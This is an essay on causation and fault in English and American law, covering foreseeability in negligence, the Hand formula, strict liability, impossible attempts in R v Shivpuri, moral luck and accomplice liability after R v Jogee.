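A factory worker relied on *Hughes* in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Co* (1963) and lost. An asbestos cover had slipped into a cauldron of molten sodium cyanide and caused a chemical explosion that sprayed him with the liquid. He argued that he should recover for his burns because burns from a splash were foreseeable. The Court of Appeal thought the explosion too different from a splash. Merrills defends the distinction by arguing that the Post Office in *Hughes* had left children with an obvious danger, whereas the factory had used such covers for years without any reason to think them dangerous. The distinction is plausible, but it means that the way an accident happens can still matter if it is strange enough.

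Under the "thin skull" rule, the extent of an injury need not be foreseeable. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1961), molten metal burned the lip of a worker whose employer had given him inadequate protection. The tissue was already premalignant, and the burn led to a cancer that killed him. The employer was liable for the death because a burn was foreseeable, even if cancer was not.

Merrills argues that without this rule, the people who most need protection would receive the least. The rule is also symmetrical, because a defendant who injures an unusually robust person pays only for the smaller injury. Without the rule, courts would often have to guess how much of an illness was foreseeable when doctors disagreed about its cause.

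The distinction between the kind and the extent of damage can still produce odd results. If the board in *Polemis* had broken through an unexpectedly weak hull and sunk the ship, the owners could probably have recovered the whole loss, because impact damage was foreseeable. Yet under the *Wagon Mound* rule they would recover nothing for losing the same ship to an unforeseeable fire.

The foreseeability limit does not protect a dishonest defendant. In *Smith New Court Securities v Scrimgeour Vickers* (1996), a buyer overpaid for shares because of a seller's lies, and the shares then collapsed because of a separate fraud that neither side had known about. The House of Lords allowed the buyer to recover the whole loss. In deceit, the defendant must pay for all the loss that flows directly from the transaction, so a rule close to the one in *Polemis* still applies to people who intend to mislead.

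### The man of ordinary prudence

Most negligence claims do not depend on what the defendant believed. The leading case is *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837). Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land, close to Vaughan's cottages. Neighbours warned him repeatedly that the hay might catch fire, but he said he would "chance it". He made an opening through the stack to act as a chimney, but the hay ignited and the cottages burned down.

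Menlove's lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement and should not suffer for lacking "the highest order of intelligence". Chief Justice Tindal rejected this defence because a standard based on each person's judgement would vary as much as the length of people's feet. A landowner had to take as much care as a man of ordinary prudence would.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, defended this standard more fully in *The Common Law* (1881). He argued that the accidents of a man born hasty and awkward are as troublesome to his neighbours as if he had been careless, even if the courts of Heaven might excuse him. People who live together need to be able to expect a certain level of care from one another. Holmes added that a court would find it very hard to measure how much foresight a particular person was capable of.

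The standard can be unfair to someone who lacks the capacity to meet it, a capacity Hart thought necessary for criminal punishment. Tort law makes some allowance for children and for physical disabilities such as blindness, but very little for poor judgement. If Menlove really was incapable of doing better, negligence was close to strict liability for him. That is easier to accept in tort than in criminal law, because excusing him would leave Vaughan to bear the loss caused by Menlove's limitations.

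Actual knowledge can still increase a person's liability. Simonds wrote that a defendant should have to pay for indirect damage "if he foresaw or could reasonably foresee" the events that led to it. An engineer who knew that this oil burned easily on water could not avoid liability by showing that ordinary engineers did not know this.

### Weighing risks against precautions

Judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge loaded with flour had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand wrote that the barge owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting loss and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. He held that the attendant should have been aboard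 during working hours, so the barge's owner had to bear part of the loss.

Suppose checking a ship's valve costs $20 of an engineer's time. Without the check, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a spill that leads to a $2 million fire. The expected loss from fire is $2,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = $200, so it is negligent not to check. If the check only reduces the chance of fire to 1 in 50,000, the remaining expected loss is $40, so the check is worth $160, which is still more than it costs. But if the only precaution were to delay the ship for a day at a cost of $5,000, the risk of fire would not justify it.

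The formula also helps to explain the first *Wagon Mound* decision. Suppose a reasonable engineer would see no chance of fire but a one in two chance of fouling a slipway, at a cost of $300. The expected loss is $150, so failing to spend $20 on the check is still negligent. But only the risk of fouling makes it negligent, and the Privy Council would not award compensation for a fire when the risk of fire played no part in making the conduct careless. On the findings in the second case, the risk of fire was enough to require the precaution.

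P is the probability that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have estimated beforehand, using what that person knew or ought to have known. Even if the engineer was sure that oil could not burn on water, and so put the probability at zero, this would not protect him if he should have known better. Courts also do not use the probability that scientists calculate after the accident. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed in 1947 by an anaesthetic contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers. The hospital was not negligent, because in 1947 nobody knew that this could happen.

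Courts seldom have numbers to put into the formula, as Hand admitted in a later case. The formula also treats a saving to one person and a danger to another as if the same person bore both. Some philosophers of tort object that a company should not be free to expose strangers to a serious risk of death just because safety would cost it slightly more.

Ordinary people seem to judge negligence more by whether a precaution is common than by whether its benefits exceed its costs. Published experiments found this pattern in human subjects, and *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) reproduced it with language models as simulated subjects. This suggests that jurors deciding what a reasonable person would do may largely be asking what most people do.

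Hand did not think custom should settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Evidence of what people regard as normal is useful to a court, but it cannot show that the normal practice is careful enough.

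### Can any harm be called foreseeable?

Critics of the foreseeability test object that its result depends on how a court describes the accident. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council had left a rotting boat on its land. Two teenage boys jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them and left him paralysed. The Court of Appeal thought it foreseeable that children might climb on the boat and fall through the planks, but not that they would prop it up and work underneath. The House of Lords described the risk more broadly, as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt, and ruled for the injured boy.

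A judge can therefore choose a general description to compensate a victim or a detailed one to protect a defendant. Justice David Eagleson of the California Supreme Court complained in 1989 of "clear judicial days on which a court can foresee forever". Hindsight adds to the problem by making harm seem more foreseeable. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who judged in advance, 24 per cent thought it should, compared with 57 per cent of those who knew that a flood had happened.

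The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, offers a partial answer by limiting liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her toe. The hunter was negligent because the child might shoot someone, so he is not liable for her broken toe, even though anyone could foresee that a child might drop something heavy.

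This approach makes a court explain why the conduct was negligent before it describes the harm. In *Jolley*, leaving the boat was careless because children play with such things in unpredictable ways, and this reason covers an injury from the boat falling off a jack as well as one from rotten planks giving way. In the first *Wagon Mound* case, spilling the oil was careless because it would make a mess, and this reason does not cover the fire.

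The Restatement does not remove the problem, and its drafters accept that no rule fixes how general the description should be. Merrills discusses *Tremain v Pike* (1969), in which a man on a farm fell ill after contact with rats' urine. The judge thought this different in kind from a rat bite, but Merrills thinks the judge could reasonably have treated both as part of the danger from rats. If the farmer was careless in letting rats multiply, the reason for controlling them may also have included the risk of disease from their urine.

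### Compensation without fault

Some defendants have to pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. Water burst through disused mine shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been negligent himself, but the courts held that someone who puts land to an unusual use by bringing a dangerous thing onto it must pay if that thing escapes and does damage.

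The usual justification for strict liability is that people who create an unusual danger for their own benefit should pay for the harm it does to others. The mine owner had gained nothing from the reservoir and could do little about it. The objections to criminal strict liability have less force here, because an order to pay compensation is not a conviction. In 1980 the legal scholar Steven Shavell made an economic argument similar to Wasserstrom's, that strict liability, unlike negligence, gives even careful people a reason to do something dangerous less often.

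American courts applied similar reasoning to defective products. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that the manufacturer should be liable without proof of negligence. He reasoned that the manufacturer was best placed to prevent defects and could spread the cost of injuries among its customers, while the waitress could not investigate what had gone wrong in the factory. His court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963.

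Even in product liability, causation alone is not enough. A sharp kitchen knife can cut its owner without being defective. Many American courts decide whether a product's design is defective by weighing its foreseeable risks against the cost of a safer design. British law lets a producer escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

Simonds had left *Rylands* aside in 1961, but *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1993) extended the foreseeability limit to it. For years, workers at a tannery had spilled small amounts of a solvent on a concrete floor. It seeped into the chalk below and travelled more than a mile to a borehole that a water company had bought. The water later failed new purity standards, and the company had to find another supply at a cost of about £1 million.

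The House of Lords ruled for the tannery. Lord Goff relied partly on the second *Wagon Mound* decision, which had held that foreseeability is also necessary in nuisance, the tort of interfering with someone's use of land. He concluded that a defendant may be liable under *Rylands* despite taking all reasonable care, but only for damage of a foreseeable kind. Nobody at the tannery could have foreseen at the time of the spills that a little solvent on the floor would make a distant water supply unusable. At most, a reasonable supervisor would have worried that the fumes might overcome someone.

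## R v Shivpuri: guilt for a harm that was believed in but never caused

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant's carelessness did some damage, but a person can be guilty of a criminal attempt without causing any, even if the intended crime could never have succeeded. The leading English authority on such attempts is the House of Lords' decision in *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986), which concerned a man who thought he was distributing smuggled drugs.

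On a visit to India, Shivpuri met a man named Desai, who offered him £1,000 to take delivery of a suitcase in England and pass on the packages of drugs inside it. A courier brought the suitcase to Cambridge. In November 1982 Shivpuri took one package to Southall station, where officers arrested him with the man he had come to meet. He confessed fully and said he had believed the drugs were heroin or cannabis. Scientists then analysed the powder and found that it was snuff or a similar harmless vegetable matter.

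Shivpuri could not be guilty of dealing in illegally imported drugs, because there were no drugs. The prosecution charged him with attempting to deal in and harbour them. At his trial he said he had tested the powder and knew it was harmless, but the jury did not believe him and convicted. The House of Lords unanimously upheld the convictions.

### Attempting the impossible

Under the older judge-made law, impossibility was often a defence. In *Haughton Appellant and Smith Respondent* (1973), the defendant had arranged to dispose of a load of stolen goods, but the police had already taken control of it. Goods in police custody no longer count as stolen, so the House of Lords held that he had not attempted to handle stolen goods, whatever he believed.

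Parliament replaced the old law of attempt with the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*. Under section 1, a person who intends to commit an offence and does something "more than merely preparatory" to committing it is guilty of an attempt, even if the facts make the offence impossible. Courts must judge the person's intention as if the facts had been as the person believed them to be.

Lord Bridge, who gave the main speech in *Shivpuri*, found the Act simple to apply. Shivpuri plainly intended to receive and pass on drugs that he knew had been smuggled into England. He had also gone beyond preparation by keeping the packages and taking one to the station. His lawyers could argue that nobody can get close to completing an impossible crime. Bridge replied that the act need only be more than preparatory to the crime the person has in mind, since otherwise the Act would contradict itself.

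The Lords had decided the opposite a year earlier in *Anderton v Ryan* (1985), and Bridge had written one of the two leading opinions. A woman had bought a cheap video recorder that she believed was stolen. The court had to assume that it was not, and a majority held that she had not attempted to handle stolen goods. Bridge wrote then that her purchase was "objectively innocent" and that only her mind was guilty. He worried about convicting a man who takes his own umbrella from a stand, meaning to steal someone else's, or an art dealer who sells a genuine Picasso believing it to be a fake. He thought a pickpocket who puts a hand into an empty pocket was different, because reaching into someone's pocket is already a guilty act.

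In *Shivpuri*, Bridge admitted that this distinction did not work, because every failed attempt is objectively innocent in the sense that no offence results from it. A man who stabs a bolster on his own bed, believing it is his enemy, is attempting murder, but he does nothing wrong if he knows it is a bolster. His movements are the same in both cases, so only his belief and intention can make the difference.

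Lord Hailsham would have distinguished the two cases in another way. Mrs Ryan believed the recorder was stolen, but her aim was only to get a cheap one, whereas Shivpuri's whole purpose was to get drugs past customs. Antony Duff's test of failure supports this distinction. Her purchase would have been just as successful if the recorder was not stolen, while Shivpuri would have failed if he had delivered snuff. But Bridge pointed out that if the recorder had really been stolen, she would have been guilty of handling it even if she only wanted a bargain. The Act required the court to treat the facts as she believed them to be.

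The Lords therefore overruled *Anderton v Ryan*. They had never before used their power to depart from precedent on such a recent decision. Bridge thought that a serious error was best corrected quickly, and that nobody could have relied on this one, since anyone who did would have had to believe he was acting innocently. He also acknowledged an article by Glanville Williams that attacked the earlier decision, and described the article as "not conspicuous for its moderation".

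The decision leaves the owner of the umbrella guilty of attempted theft. The Law Commission had accepted this in 1980 because it thought nobody would bother to prosecute such a case, but Mrs Ryan's prosecution had shown that somebody might. Proof is also a problem, because carrying snuff to a railway station or buying a second-hand recorder is not suspicious in itself, and the prosecution has to rely heavily on what the accused says. This is a reason for courts to be careful with confessions in these cases, but a weaker reason to acquit someone like Shivpuri, who had agreed to join a smuggling operation and had done everything he was asked to do.

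### Imagined crimes

A mistake about the law has a different effect. A man named Taaffe brought packages into England that he thought contained currency, and he wrongly believed that importing currency was illegal. The packages actually contained cannabis. The prosecution charged him with being knowingly concerned in evading the ban on importing cannabis.

The House of Lords held in *Regina v Taaffe* (1984) that Taaffe must be judged on the facts as he believed them to be. He believed he was importing money, and importing money was lawful, so he was not guilty. He would have been guilty if he had thought the packages held prohibited goods of any kind, because the prosecution has to prove only that a smuggler knew the goods were prohibited, not which goods they were.

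Futility Closet (2020) quotes Duff's remark in *Criminal Attempts* that Taaffe was certainly trying to commit a crime, if we describe what he did in terms of his own beliefs about both the facts and the law. But a charge of attempt would have failed, because importing currency was not an offence. Under the 1981 Act, liability for an attempt depends on the facts as the defendant believed them to be and the law as it actually is.

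What each man was trying to do justifies convicting Shivpuri and acquitting Taaffe, even though both carried packages for someone else and both thought they were breaking the law. Shivpuri was trying to distribute heroin or cannabis, which Parliament had prohibited. Taaffe was trying to do something that Parliament had chosen to allow, and punishing him for it would mean that his mistake about the law had created a crime. Similarly, a man who sleeps with a woman of 17, wrongly thinking that the age of consent is 18, has committed no offence. If he knows that the age of consent is 16 but believes she is 15, he could in theory be guilty of an attempt.

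### The poisoned drink

Shivpuri's belief was false and no harm followed, whereas in *R v White* (1910) the intended harm did occur, but apparently from another cause. John White wanted his mother's money and put potassium cyanide in her drink. She died, but the summary of *Rex v White* records that her body contained no trace of cyanide and that, on the medical evidence, she had not died of poisoning. The dose was also too small to kill her.

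The trial judge, Mr Justice Darling, told the jury that they should not convict White of murder. He added that the cause of her death was immaterial to a charge of attempted murder, according to *Mother's Death from Fright* (1910), a report in New Zealand's Manawatu Herald. A man who fires a pistol at someone and misses is still guilty of attempted murder. The jury convicted White of attempted murder, and Darling sentenced him to penal servitude for life.

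The court upheld White's conviction on appeal, even though the dose was too small to kill. Mr Justice Bray explained that someone who means to kill by slow poisoning is guilty of attempted murder on giving the first dose, even if it would be harmless without the others. Buying the poison would not have been an attempt.

White intended to kill his mother and acted on that intention, and she died the same evening. If she would have died then without the drink, his act fails the but-for test, and he is no guiltier in law than if she had put the glass down and lived for another twenty years.

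### Grading success and failure

If the cyanide had killed his mother, White would have faced a mandatory death sentence. English law has since narrowed the gap between the penalties for attempts and completed crimes. Under section 4 of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, the maximum sentence for attempted murder is life imprisonment, and most other attempts have the same maximum as the completed crime. But a life sentence is mandatory for murder, and in practice judges give shorter sentences for attempts and take account of how badly the victim was hurt.

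The *Model Penal Code* likewise grades most attempts as seriously as the completed crime. Its drafters thought that a failed criminal needs much the same correction as a successful one. The gravest crimes are an exception, so attempted murder is a felony of the second degree rather than the first. A court may also reduce the offence, or in extreme cases dismiss the prosecution, if the method was so unlikely to work that neither the conduct nor the person is a public danger. This would cover someone who sticks pins in a doll to kill a neighbour. Many American states punish attempts less severely than the Code recommends. California, for example, generally halves the prison term.

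The outcome also matters because of how the offences are defined. In English law, murder requires only an intention to cause serious injury, but attempted murder requires an intention to kill. So a man who stabs someone, meaning only to injure him badly, is guilty of murder if the victim dies but not of attempted murder if the victim lives. People who do not intend any harm cannot be guilty of attempting it, so a reckless driver who happens to hit nobody is guilty only of the bad driving itself.

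### Moral luck

We blame a murderer more than someone who attempts murder, even if the attempt failed only because the victim tripped just as the bullet arrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* notes that ordinary judgements like this seem to violate the Control Principle, the natural idea that people are to blame only for what they can control.

Bernard Williams introduced the term "moral luck" in a 1976 paper. His main example was a partly fictional version of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he has the talent to be a great artist. Williams argued that only success could justify the choice, so whether Gauguin was justified depends on something he could not have known when he made it.

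Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979), a revised version of his reply to Williams, applied the idea to crime and negligence. A gunman's culpability seems to depend on whether a bird flies into the path of the bullet. Someone who leaves a baby in a bath with the water running has done something awful if the baby drowns, but has merely been careless if it does not. The person can know this while running upstairs to check, so the harsher judgement is not just an emotional reaction to the death.

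Nagel suggested that in such cases overall culpability corresponds to the mental fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. This explains why a driver who is entirely without fault is not to blame for a death, since zero multiplied by anything is zero. Taken literally, though, it would also make Shivpuri blameless, because he caused no harm. A formula such as fault × (1 + harm) would fit both cases, because harm would then increase blame only where there was already fault.

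Nagel thought it irrational to hold people responsible for the contributions of fate, and compared doing so to strict liability. But he doubted that anyone could consistently stop. What people are like and which temptations they meet are also largely matters of luck. If we discount everything outside a person's control, there may be nothing left to judge.

### Should the gunman who misses get less?

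Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan blame people only for choosing to impose a risk, so they would ignore the outcome. They regard the choice as complete once a person has set the risk in motion and can no longer be sure of stopping it. After someone fires a gun, for example, whether the bullet hits depends on physics rather than on any further choice by the shooter. Some formal measures of blame ignore the outcome for the same reason.

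The view that outcomes should not affect punishment is persuasive for a gunman who misses by an inch. It is harder to apply to the thousands of drivers who read a message at the wheel and hurt nobody. On this view, they deserve the same punishment as an equally careless driver who kills a child. The state would have to either imprison a great many people for uneventful journeys or merely fine the driver who killed the child.

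Michael Moore, an American philosopher of criminal law, argued in *Placing Blame* (1997) that results do affect what people deserve, relying partly on feelings of guilt. A driver who carelessly kills a child feels far guiltier than a careless driver who narrowly misses one, and we would think less of him if he did not. This is fairly weak evidence because, as Williams observed, even a driver who has done nothing wrong feels terrible about killing a child. Psychologists have since tested more directly how people judge failed attempts.

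Moore's argument about control is better. In the ordinary sense, a marksman controls whether he hits a target ten metres away. He lacks control only in a much stricter sense, because something he cannot influence might intervene. But in that sense nobody controls their own choices either, since a coughing fit or a telephone call might have prevented them. Defenders of equal punishment therefore need another reason to base punishment on the choice alone. They can say that the law addresses people when they are deciding what to do, and that once the trigger is pulled there is no decision left to guide. This is a good reason to prohibit the shot whether or not it hits, but it does not settle whether a gunman who misses deserves as much punishment as one who hits.

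David Lewis (1989), in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, looked for a justification for punishing successful crimes more heavily than failed attempts that did not depend on the successful criminal being worse. He imagined two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy with equal malice, but only Dee hits. Lewis could find no reason in the usual aims of punishment to treat them differently. They are equally wicked and equally dangerous, and a heavier penalty for success cannot deter success in particular, because nobody who tries to kill makes a separate choice about whether to succeed. Success is also very unreliable evidence that a person tried harder.

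Lewis then described a lottery. A court that finds a man guilty of exposing his victim to an 80 per cent risk of death makes him draw from ten straws, eight of them short, and executes him if he draws a short one. If the risk was 40 per cent, only four are short. Lewis changed this scheme in steps. An official could draw the straws before the trial, and defendants whose straw was long could serve a short prison sentence if convicted, so that people took the verdict seriously. The official could replace the straws with an exact re-enactment of the crime, which would match the risk perfectly but endanger a new victim. The last step, which matches existing law, is to use the original crime as its own re-enactment, so that the criminal loses the lottery if the victim dies and wins if the victim lives.

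Suppose the penalties are prison terms instead of execution, with thirty years for murder and ten for an attempt. Someone who shoots with an 80 per cent chance of killing faces an average sentence of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 years. At 40 per cent, the average is 18 years. Riskier attempts therefore get longer sentences on average, although no court has to measure the risk.

Whether this is fair depends on whether a lottery can treat people equally. Dee and Dum face the same odds, and we accept lotteries when we have to share out a burden that cannot be divided. But prison sentences can be divided, so there is less need for a lottery here. Lewis doubted that the practice was just and wrote, "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not." His scheme exposes a criminal to the risk he really imposed, which has an odd consequence for impossible attempts. A man who stabs a bolster believing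 it is his enemy imposes no risk, so he is always going to win the lottery, although he is as ready to kill as Dee. In *Shivpuri*, the Lords convicted a man who had also imposed no risk.

### When the plan succeeds by accident

In the cases so far, the intended result either did not happen or had another cause. In what philosophers call a "deviant causal chain", a person's act causes the intended result, but not in the way the person planned. Sara Bernstein (2018), in *Deviant Causation and the Law*, gives the example of an assassin who shoots at a victim and misses. The noise wakes a second assassin, sent by a different agency to kill the same person, and the second assassin shoots the victim dead. If the first had not fired, the second would have stayed asleep and the victim would have lived.

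Most people would say that the first assassin only attempted murder, even though all the usual elements of murder seem to be present. The assassin fired a gun to kill the victim. The victim died, and would not have died without the shot.

Bernstein argues that the law must treat the first assassin as having completed the crime, but this overlooks the requirement of legal cause. Courts usually hold that another person's free and deliberate act breaks the chain of causation, and the second assassin's decision to shoot was such an act. This answer works only when a second person is involved. In another of her examples, a missed shot startles a herd of water buffalo, which trample the victim to death. Under the *Model Penal Code*, jurors would have to decide whether that death was too accidental to count against the gunman, with no guidance from the Code on how to decide.

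Requiring the result to be foreseeable would not help, since it is clearly foreseeable that someone will die when an assassin shoots at them. Requiring an unbroken physical process from the act to the death would not help either. If a badly aimed bullet dislodges a boulder that rolls downhill and crushes the victim, the process is unbroken. Requiring everything to go to plan would be too strict. If a bullet misses, bounces off a slab of marble and kills the person the gunman was aiming at, he is surely a murderer.

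People who kill can also be mistaken about how they caused the death. In *Thabo Meli v R* (1954), several men struck a victim on the head, believed they had killed him, and rolled him over a low cliff to make his death look like an accident. He was still alive and died of exposure. The men argued that the blows had not killed him and that they had not intended to kill when they disposed of what they thought was a body. The Privy Council upheld their murder convictions because it regarded the whole plan as a single transaction.

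The intention has to cause the result in a way that is close enough to the plan, and Bernstein doubts that anyone can say precisely how close. Some cases are clearer because the act that caused the death was not yet an attempt to kill. Bernstein imagines a woman who is driving to a shop to buy a hatchet for a murder when she carelessly runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be her intended victim. The woman wanted this person dead, but she was not trying to kill anyone with the car, so her plan does not make the killing murder.

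White's case may itself have involved a deviant chain. The Manawatu Herald reported a theory that his mother had smelt and tasted the cyanide and died of fright. If so, his drink did kill her, but by shock rather than by poison. This is closer to the ricocheting bullet than to the second assassin, because no one else intervened and the shock came from the substance he had chosen to kill her with. If she had a weak heart, that would not have excused him, since a defendant must take his victim as he finds her. But the prosecution would still have had to prove that she died from the shock of tasting the drink and not from natural causes.

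## R v Jogee: liability for a crime that someone else commits

If an assassin's missed shot wakes a second assassin, who then shoots and kills the victim, the first is not guilty of murder because the second freely decided to shoot. If the first had urged the second to shoot, both would be guilty of murder, because English law treats a person who intentionally helps or encourages a crime as guilty of that crime. Lawyers call this person an accessory or accomplice, and the person who commits the crime the principal.

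The UK Supreme Court's decision in *R v Jogee* is the leading authority on what an accomplice must intend. On the evening of 9 June 2011, Jogee and his friend Hirsi were drinking and taking drugs in Leicester. They went to the house of Naomi Reid, who later testified that Jogee had waved a kitchen knife and talked of stabbing a man who had annoyed him. She told them her boyfriend, Fyfe, would soon be home, and they said they would sort him out.

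They returned to the house after two in the morning, although Reid had texted Jogee not to bring Hirsi again. Hirsi took a knife from the kitchen and confronted Fyfe in the hallway. Jogee stood outside, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting at Hirsi to do something to Fyfe. At one point he leaned in and said he wanted to smash the bottle over Fyfe's head, but he was too far away. Hirsi then stabbed Fyfe, who died.

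The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he had encouraged Hirsi while realising that Hirsi might stab Fyfe with intent to cause really serious harm. The jury convicted both men. In *R v Jogee* (Hughes and Toulson, 2016), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this direction was wrong because it let the jury convict Jogee of murder for what he foresaw rather than what he intended.

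### The rule in Chan Wing-Siu

The direction came from *Chan Wing-Siu v The Queen* (1985), a Privy Council case. Three men carrying knives went to a prostitute's flat to get money from her husband, and one of them stabbed him to death. There was strong evidence that all three had planned to use the knives if he resisted, which would have justified convicting them all of murder on ordinary principles. But Sir Robin Cooke upheld the convictions on a wider ground. He held that if two people set out to commit one crime and one of them committed a second in the course of it, the other was guilty of the second crime too if he had foreseen it as a possibility and carried on.

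Cooke wrote that the rule depended on "contemplation or, putting the same idea in other words, authorisation". The criminal lawyer John Smith pointed out that these are different ideas. A shoplifter who knows that his friend has a temper and might hit a guard, but hopes that he won't, has contemplated the violence without authorising it. Lord Lane, who wrote the direction used in *Woollin*, at first tried to require some understanding between the two offenders that the violence would happen if necessary. He later accepted that *Chan Wing-Siu* required only foresight.

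The House of Lords approved the rule in *R v Powell and English* (1997), although the judges saw that it treated the accomplice more harshly than the killer. A man who throws a brick, foreseeing a one in ten chance that it will seriously injure someone, is guilty of manslaughter at most if it kills. But under the rule, a man who joined a burglary foreseeing a one in ten chance that his companion would deliberately kill the householder was guilty of murder if the companion did so. Lord Steyn defended this result because he thought the law had to control group crimes, which easily escalate. A year later, in *Woollin*, he insisted that foreseeing a "substantial risk" was not enough to make the killer himself guilty of murder.

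### Why the court called it a wrong turn

Hughes and Toulson found that the Privy Council had relied on only two English cases and misunderstood both. In the 18th century an accomplice was liable for any probable consequence of the crime he encouraged, but judges had abandoned that rule by the 1830s. In *R v Collison* (1831), one of two men stealing apples at night attacked a watchman with a bludgeon. The judge told the jury to acquit the other man of the attack unless both men had set out intending to resist arrest with extreme violence.

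Later courts treated people as guilty of manslaughter when they joined in violence that went further than they intended. In *R v Reid* (1976), three men went to an army officer's house with weapons and one shot him dead at the door. The jury convicted Reid of manslaughter rather than murder, evidently because it thought he might not have intended serious harm. The Court of Appeal upheld the verdict because anyone who goes out with armed companions to frighten someone is taking part in something that may well end in death.

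This is a good answer to Steyn's argument about escalation. The old law had not let such people go free, because they could be convicted of manslaughter, which carries a sentence of up to life. Nobody had produced evidence that the old law failed to protect the public, or explained why the crime needed to be murder. Lord Hutton had argued in *Powell and English* that an accomplice to a bank robbery has time to reflect beforehand, whereas the gunman may have to decide in an instant whether to shoot. But the gunman also has time to decide whether to bring a gun, and a young man who joins friends in a bar fight may have no time to reflect.

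Parliament had also distinguished intention from foresight. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person does not intend to encourage a crime merely because encouragement was a foreseeable result of what he did. Foresight was therefore not enough for the separate offence of encouraging a crime, but under *Chan Wing-Siu* it could be enough for murder if the other person went on to kill.

Courts elsewhere have disagreed, including the High Court of Australia, which refused to follow *Jogee* later in 2016. Its earlier cases based an accomplice's liability for the second crime on his choice to join in the first, rather than on any help he gave with the second. On that view, a burglar who realises that his companion may kill, and stays, has accepted the risk. But accepting that risk is only recklessness about the death, and English law ordinarily treats reckless killing as manslaughter. The felony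 murder rule has the same weakness, because it also allows a murder conviction without an intent to kill or cause serious injury.

### Intending to help

Under *Jogee*, the prosecution must prove that the accomplice intentionally assisted or encouraged the crime. He must know any existing facts that make the principal's act criminal. If the crime requires a particular intention, as murder does, he must also intend to help the principal act with that intention. Hughes and Toulson give the example of someone who encourages a friend to borrow a bicycle without permission and return it. If the friend keeps it, he is guilty of theft, but the person who encouraged him is guilty only of the lesser offence of taking it.

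A person can intend to help with a crime without wanting it to happen. For example, he may supply a gun to give a criminal the means to commit a crime, without caring whether the criminal ever uses it. The accomplice also does not need to know exactly which crime the others will commit. In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), a member of a terrorist group guided a car to a country inn, knowing that the men in the car planned a violent attack but not whether they would shoot or bomb. He was guilty of helping with the bombing because it was one of the crimes he meant to assist.

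An intention can also be conditional. Bank robbers usually hope nobody will resist, but they may still intend to shoot anyone who does. Foresight is evidence of conditional intention, just as it is evidence of a killer's own intention. If a robber knows his partner has a loaded gun and may use it, jurors may conclude that shooting was part of the plan, but they do not have to.

The Supreme Court heard *Jogee* together with Ruddock's appeal from Jamaica. Ruddock allegedly told police that he had tied a taxi driver's hands and feet during a robbery, and that another man had then cut the driver's throat. Tying someone up makes it easier both to kill him and to steal his car, so the jury had to consider separately whether Ruddock meant to help with the killing. The trial judge had not made this clear.

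### Another person's free choice

The accomplice's state of mind matters so much because it is hard to say that he caused the crime. Glanville Williams wrote that persuading someone to act may make the act much more likely, but does not cause it the way a stove makes a kettle boil.

The House of Lords applied this reasoning in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). According to the case note *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a man asked Kennedy for "a bit to make him sleep". Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to the man, who injected himself and died. The Court of Appeal asked the Lords when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter in such a case. The Lords answered, as quoted in a later judgment published by the National Archives, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never."

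Kennedy's act easily passed the but-for test, and the danger was foreseeable, since he had warned the man to take care not to go to sleep permanently. But the man chose to inject himself, so Kennedy did not legally cause the death. Kennedy could not be an accomplice to manslaughter either, because accidentally killing oneself is not manslaughter.

If the law required an accomplice to cause the principal's crime, it would acquit almost everyone who helps a willing criminal. Accomplice liability instead depends on whether a person joined in someone else's crime, and the prosecution does not have to prove that the help made a difference. In *R v Calhaem* (1985), a woman hired a man to kill her rival. He said that he had decided not to do it, but had lost control and killed the victim when she screamed. The Court of Appeal upheld the woman's murder conviction without requiring proof that her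 encouragement had caused the killing.

However, there must be some connection between the encouragement and the crime. In a case from 1672, three men rode out to commit a highway robbery, but one left the others at Hounslow. Later that day, the other two robbed someone about three miles away. The man who left was not guilty, because by then his encouragement no longer had any effect.

### Marginal help

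Campaigners object that this allows murder convictions for very small contributions. Suppose twenty youths surround a fight, and one shouts "Get him" just before his friend pulls out a knife and kills the victim. The friend may not have heard the shout, and would probably have stabbed the victim anyway. The youth who shouted is still guilty of murder if he intended to encourage his friend to cause serious injury. He must receive the same mandatory life sentence, although his minimum term may be shorter.

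A strict but-for test of causation would create the opposite problem. If all twenty youths encouraged the attacker, each could say that the other nineteen would have been enough, so none of them would be guilty. Groups also embolden people, even if nobody can measure what each member added. These are good reasons to reject the but-for test, but a court could still require each person's help to be significant. Kim Johnson, a Labour MP, proposed this in a bill that Parliament debated in February 2024, but it did not become law.

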